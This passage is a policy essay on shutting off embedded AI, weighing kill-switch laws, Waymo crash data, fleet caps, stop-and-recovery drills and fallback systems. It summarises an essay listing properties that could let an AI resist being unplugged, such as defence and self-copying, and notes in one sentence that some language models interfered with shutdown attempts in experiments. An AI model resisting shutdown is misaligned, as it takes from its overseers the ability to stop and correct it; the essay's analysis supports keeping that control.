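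Requiring companies to have an off switch is easier to justify than giving a minister broad discretion to use it. A developer that finds its model attacking a hospital needs to be able to stop it, whatever people think of the government. California's proposal sensibly keeps the two separate by leaving the company to act first and letting the state step in if the company refuses.

The decision to shut off embedded AI should also involve someone who knows what the machine is doing. An official in Washington may have excellent evidence that a model is unsafe but no way of knowing that it is controlling the cooling of a reactor in Texas. The plant's operators would know, but the AI Kill Switch Act gives only the AI company a right to petition against an order. The company's customers are entitled to notice "to the extent practicable", and it may arrive after the model has stopped. Congress could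 let operators of hazardous equipment register in advance and receive a few minutes' warning to switch to manual control. That would leave a dangerous model running slightly longer at those sites, so an operator should have to show in a drill how many minutes the switch takes.

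## The argument for limiting AI that cannot be switched off or replaced

The argument for limiting embedded AI is that companies should find out whether their staff can run things manually before they come to rely on the AI. An operator who has to show in a drill how long the switch to manual control takes may discover that nobody at the plant can still run it by hand. Training people to do so could take months, and the plant would probably keep the AI running in the meantime.

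1. Embedded AI will sometimes fail in ways its makers did not foresee.
2. People outside the system can limit the harm if they can stop, override or repair it.
3. As more people depend on the system, stopping it costs more, so those in charge become less willing to do it.
4. Companies should therefore not deploy embedded AI more widely than they can stop and replace it, and they should have tested both.

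Someone can accept the first three steps and still reject the fourth. If the AI is safer than the people it replaces, limiting its use also leads to injuries.

### Nobody can stop it, or nobody can afford to

Sometimes nobody can stop a machine because the stop command does not arrive, the software ignores it, or an intruder controls the machine. In other cases the command would work, but using it would do too much harm. For example, a city may have no way other than driverless vehicles to get its nurses to the hospital. A separate stop circuit or a better radio link solves the problem of a lost command, but the city would still need buses and people to drive them.

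Oliver Sourbut wrote the forum essay *Can't we just unplug it?* after British Foreign Office officials asked whether they could unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. The essay lists six properties that make this hard. A system may gain power too fast for people to react (rapidity), or without their noticing its power or the harm it will do (imperceptibility). It may have no single point of failure (robustness), have means of resisting a shutdown, such as weapons or propaganda (defence), or spread by copying itself (expansionism). The sixth property is dependence, which affects whether people are willing to stop the system, while the other five mostly affect whether they can. Sourbut expected dependence to cause trouble soonest, and thought emotional attachment to AI might matter as much as economic need.

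Robustness and dependence are the most relevant to today's cars and industrial plants. Engineers install backups so that a fire or a power cut does not interrupt a service, but the same backups can keep it running after someone cuts the power on purpose.

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities that more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed at an AI safety conference. It mainly covers general-purpose AI, but it uses driving to show that an off switch is difficult because some other system has to take over the driving after a shutdown. It identifies balancing efficiency and safety as the main difficulty with overrides. It also calls for a way to measure how far people have meaningful control of a system. A law requiring companies to install a reliable off switch may therefore demand something engineers do not yet know how to build for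 every system.

In experiments, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, which is a good reason to keep the off switch outside the model's control.

### Faults that appear only in use

Waymo's recalls are ample evidence for the first step of the argument, that AI-controlled machines fail unexpectedly. Ordinary machines do too, but thousands of AI-controlled machines may share a fault that engineers cannot be sure they have removed.

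However, companies find many of these faults only by deploying their machines. A test track does not contain every arrangement of cones, and simulations mostly contain what somebody thought to simulate. If regulators kept driverless cars off the road until engineers had found every fault, the engineers would never find some of the faults that the limit was meant to guard against.

Slower deployment delays the discovery of a fault without making it safer, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a fault causes one dangerous incident every 10 million miles, and engineers need to see three incidents before they recognise the pattern. That takes about 30 million miles for a fleet of any size. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week covers that distance in seven and a half weeks, while a fleet a tenth as large needs almost a year and a half. Both fleets have three incidents before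 engineers recognise the pattern.

The difference arises during the repair. If this takes another eight weeks, the large fleet can expect about three more incidents and the small one will probably have none. But the company with the large fleet could avoid most of these incidents by withdrawing the affected function as soon as it recognised the fault. A company that can do this reliably has a good claim to expand faster. The case for gradual deployment is therefore compatible with the argument for limits, as long as the limits loosen when a company shows it can intervene.

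### Whether stopping the machine reduces the harm

The second step of the argument needs more qualification, because a stop can itself cause harm, as in San Francisco and Wuhan, or come too late to prevent an injury. Outside intervention mainly limits how often a fault recurs, which is a large benefit when thousands of machines have the same fault.

Intruders and governments could also misuse a fleet's off switch. If the AI rarely fails, the switch might cause more harm than it prevents. Suppose that in a given year a stop will be needed with probability *p* and will prevent harm *H*, and that someone will misuse the switch with probability *q* and cause harm *M*. The switch is worth having only if *pH* is greater than *qM*.

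Better security reduces *q*. Song and colleagues want research on emergency procedures that do not create new vulnerabilities, including checks that the procedures can withstand human error and deliberate exploitation. A fallback system reduces *M*, because a malicious shutdown does much less damage if buses or a conventional controller can take over within the hour. The fallback also makes it less disruptive to use the switch for its proper purpose, so the danger of misuse is a stronger reason to provide a fallback than to omit the switch.

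### How dependence makes people reluctant to intervene

The law professors Smith and Wansley argue in *Regulating Robotaxis* that regulators have a brief opportunity to set conditions for driverless taxis. A few fleet owners are easier to regulate than millions of drivers, but new requirements will become harder to impose as the service spreads and becomes popular. Uber, for example, established itself in cities before governments could enforce existing rules or write new ones. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who wrote about it in 1980.

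Robotaxi companies could also drive other means of transport out of business. Smith and Wansley mainly worry that a monopolist would then raise fares, especially for people who had given up their cars. The same people would have no way to get around if a regulator suspended the monopolist's fleet, so they would have good reason to oppose the suspension even if they agreed that the software was dangerous.

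Sourbut asks who "we" refers to when people say "we" will unplug a system. The people who would lose their transport or jobs in a shutdown know who they are, but nobody knows who will be injured in the next crash.

So far, though, driverless cars only weakly support the third step. California restricted Waymo within days of an incident, and Wuhan managed for months without Baidu's normal service. Both places could do without the cars because people had other ways to travel. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year. A fleet that covers 4 million miles a week accounts for less than 0.01% of that. For cars, the third step is a forecast about a much larger fleet, but it already describes some plants, such as the one in Yokkaichi where a person cannot operate both of the AI's valves at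 once.

Dependence is also often a sign that a technology works. Hospitals depend on electricity, and it would have been foolish for them to reject it until they could manage without it. But they have generators, because patients on ventilators cannot wait for the power company. How long users can wait is a better guide to the danger than how many users there are. A student can do without an AI tutor for a week and most taxi passengers can wait an hour, but a car travelling at speed needs a substitute for its driving software almost immediately.

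### Waymo's crash record

The best objection to limits is that they could lead to injuries that a safer, driverless car would have prevented. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of US state highway safety offices, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept the deaths that human drivers cause.

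Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. According to Waymo, its cars had 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers, or 95% fewer. For crashes with any reported injury, its cars' rate was 0.67, against 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% lower. Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93% less frequent. The figures include crashes that were not Waymo's fault.

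The serious-injury figure is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. A count that small could partly be luck. But even if the cars' true rate would normally produce nine crashes, the reduction would still be about 85%.

#### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo must report even minor crashes to the federal government, while human drivers often report nothing. The company therefore concentrates on crashes that cause an injury or deploy an airbag, which people are less likely to hide. For injury crashes, it also raises the human rate, assuming that 32% go unreported. It makes no such correction for serious injuries. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ within a city. It cannot make the same adjustment for the time of day, because it lacks the data on human driving.

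The comparison depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used a different method for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. They read the companies' crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, 68% fewer per mile than for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

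That is almost the same percentage as Waymo's, but the underlying rates differ. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 3.77. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes and its weighting towards riskier districts probably explain much of the gap. Even in a deliberately harsh comparison with the lower human rate, the Waymo cars' rate of 0.67, which includes minor alleged injuries, is 55% lower.

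#### What could make the cars look too safe

Some critics quoted by Infobae say the comparison mainly shows the benefit of automatic emergency braking, because the human drivers include people in old cars. An insurance study described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) partly answers them. It compared claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those for the latest human-driven cars, and Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims. The reinsurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, so it was not fully independent.

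Empty cars complicate comparisons of injury rates, because a driverless car on its way to pick someone up has nobody inside to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined 167 driverless crashes from several companies. Someone was hurt in 14% of the crashes with an empty car and 44% of those with people on board, compared with 66% of the crashes of human-driven cars. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. Jang's analysis does not measure how often the cars crash. As Teoh and colleagues note, having fewer people at risk may also be a real benefit, though empty cars on extra trips would add to traffic.

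There is little evidence about deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in their Waymo sample, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance. They also relied on Waymo's mileage figures, because other companies do not publish enough of theirs. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the current data system "isn't good enough" to continuously monitor a large expansion.

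Still, the results of several methods agree, so it is reasonable to conclude that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the streets where they have driven most. The evidence does not cover freeways, snow, other companies' cars, or harm without a crash, such as a delayed ambulance. Phil Koopman told Infobae that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down rare situations and traffic jams. An average over past miles is especially poor evidence about a fault that the cars share but that has not yet caused a crash.

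### An illustration: withdrawing the fleet or leaving the fault

This comparison uses Waymo's crash rates and an invented fault. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, roughly what Waymo reports for its own cars, or about 17 million miles in a 30-day month. If the fleet stopped for a month and human drivers covered all those miles, they would have about 3.4 more serious-injury crashes than the fleet (17 × (0.21 − 0.01)). Waymo's estimate that its cars prevent one such crash about every eight days gives a similar result.

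Now suppose that every car has the same fault and that a repair will take a month.

| What the fault does if the fleet keeps driving | Expected serious-injury crashes from the fault | Extra crashes if the fleet stops | Less harmful choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes one crash a month | 1 | 3.4 | Keep driving |
| Has a 1% chance of causing 100 crashes | 1 | 3.4 | Keep driving |
| Has a 10% chance of causing 100 crashes | 10 | 3.4 | Stop the fleet |

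When a fault causes an occasional crash, keeping the fleet on the road is the better choice, even though the fault's victims would be easy to identify and the people saved by the fleet would not. Taking the fleet off the road becomes the better choice if the chance of 100 crashes exceeds 3.4%.

Human drivers would not take over all of the fleet's miles, because some of its cars drive empty and some passengers would take a train or stay at home. If human drivers took over only half the miles, stopping the fleet would cause 1.7 extra crashes, and the threshold would fall by half, to 1.7%. But an estimate of the chance of a mass failure could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, so that chance usually decides the result.

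If a fleet has run for 60 months without a mass failure, the monthly chance of one could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. That is above the threshold, so a clean record doesn't show that the risk is low enough. The record also doesn't cover a fault introduced by last week's update. Engineers would have to estimate the probability of a mass failure from what they know about the fault, such as whether a common event like heavy rain could trigger it in every car at once.

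A partial restriction can be better than either leaving the fault in place or shutting the whole fleet down. Suppose the company could avoid nearly all the danger by giving up a tenth of its miles, perhaps by keeping its cars off certain roads. The extra human driving would cause about 0.34 crashes. This is much less than the harm from any of the faults in the table, so the company would not need to know the probability of a fault very precisely. The ability to withdraw one function therefore saves lives, because the regulator does not have to choose between a dangerous fault and a dangerous shutdown.

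### A ban, a cap, a drill or a fallback

A government could limit embedded AI in several ways. Some address machines that nobody can stop, while others address machines that could be stopped, but only with unacceptable consequences.

| Limit | Can someone stop the AI? | Can something replace it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | The question does not arise | Existing services continue | All the benefits of the AI |
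| Cap on fleet size | Not necessarily | More likely, since other services keep customers | Slower growth, even for a careful company |
| Approval tied to drills | The drill tests this | Only if the drill includes running without the AI | Interrupted service |
| Required fallback system | Not necessarily | Yes, if it does not share the fault | Idle equipment and staff |

A ban is the most reliable way to prevent dependence, but if Waymo's safety record is even roughly right, banning driverless taxis would cause more injuries than it prevented. A ban makes more sense where stopping the AI would itself cause a disaster and nothing else could take over, such as when an AI controller is the only protection against an explosion.

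A cap is cheaper and easy to check, but the number is hard to choose. A city could reasonably base it on how many trips other services could take over at short notice. If driverless taxis carried 50,000 trips a day and buses and human taxi drivers could absorb 30,000 of them, a shutdown would leave 20,000 trips a day without a replacement. The city could hold the fleet at its present size until the other services had more spare capacity. It would have to repeat the calculation every year, since taxi drivers leave the trade as they lose customers.

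#### Drills as a condition of growth

Smith and Wansley want regulators to make robotaxi companies take part in emergency simulations. These would test whether a company has enough cars and can cope with lost communications, too few staff, debris on the roads, and officers directing traffic at hundreds of junctions. They would also apply the requirement to companies that supply automated driving for private cars.

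A stop-and-recovery drill would go further and take the fleet out of service. The company would clear its cars from the streets, the city would see how people travelled without them, and the company would then restore service in stages. A drill at 3 a.m. would be convenient but nearly useless, because few people travel then. An outside observer should set the time limits for passing beforehand and choose the day without telling the company, which might otherwise bring in extra staff.

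Such drills also carry a risk of injury. By the figures in the illustration, stopping the whole fleet for one day causes about 0.11 extra serious-injury crashes, so an annual drill would cause about one every nine years. Drills in one city at a time would reveal much the same problems, and most could be shorter than a day. The risk seems acceptable if it means discovering before an emergency that the off switch does not work.

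Passing a drill is weaker evidence than failing one. A company that passed ten drills in a row could still have a system that fails one time in four. Drills are mainly a way to find problems, and regulators should expect early drills to go badly. If a company lost its permit whenever it failed a drill, it would have a reason to make the drills easy. It would be better to hold the fleet at its current size until the company passes.

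#### What counts as a replacement

Smith and Wansley also propose a reserve of cars for emergencies such as hurricanes. A profit-maximising company will not keep enough cars for an evacuation, because most would stand idle the rest of the year and price-gouging laws limit what it can charge when demand soars. Emergency officials would therefore set the size of the reserve, and regulators would divide responsibility for it among companies by market share.

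Extra robotaxis would help people flee a storm, but not if a software fault had stopped the fleet, because the extra vehicles would have the same fault. Smith and Wansley also suggest access to buses with human drivers, which would help in both cases. A competitor's robotaxis might also help if the two companies use different driving software and cloud providers.

For a hosted AI model, the equivalent is "safe fallback" regulation, which would require the developer to prepare a weaker but more trusted model, or a system without AI, and to test the switch to it in advance. In an emergency, the developer would shut down the dangerous model and send customers' requests to the replacement until engineers had found and repaired the problem. Without this requirement, a developer would probably spend too little on a backup, because it earns the revenue from normal operation while other people bear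 much of the harm from a catastrophe.

An older model kept as a fallback may have the same vulnerability as the new one, particularly if both learned from similar data. After five years of rapid progress, the last fully trusted model might also be too weak for the work customers expect. Developers could approve a newer fallback every year, but only if they had good reason to trust it. For embedded AI, a simple controller or a trained person will often be a better replacement than another model, because either is less likely to fail in the same way.

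A fallback can provide less than the normal service. A city might reserve its limited buses and drivers for hospital staff, dialysis patients and people who cannot walk far, and let everyone else wait. A plant could produce less while its operators run it by hand. Planning for reduced service makes the fallback requirement much cheaper to meet, and it also means someone has to decide in advance whose trips are essential.

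Smith and Wansley suggest that the state could subsidise the reserve fleet. That is fair for evacuation buses, which would be useful in a hurricane even if there were no robotaxis. But the robotaxi company should pay for the capacity that a city needs only because the company's software might fail. Otherwise the public would pay for its dependence on the company, and the company would have little reason to keep that dependence small.
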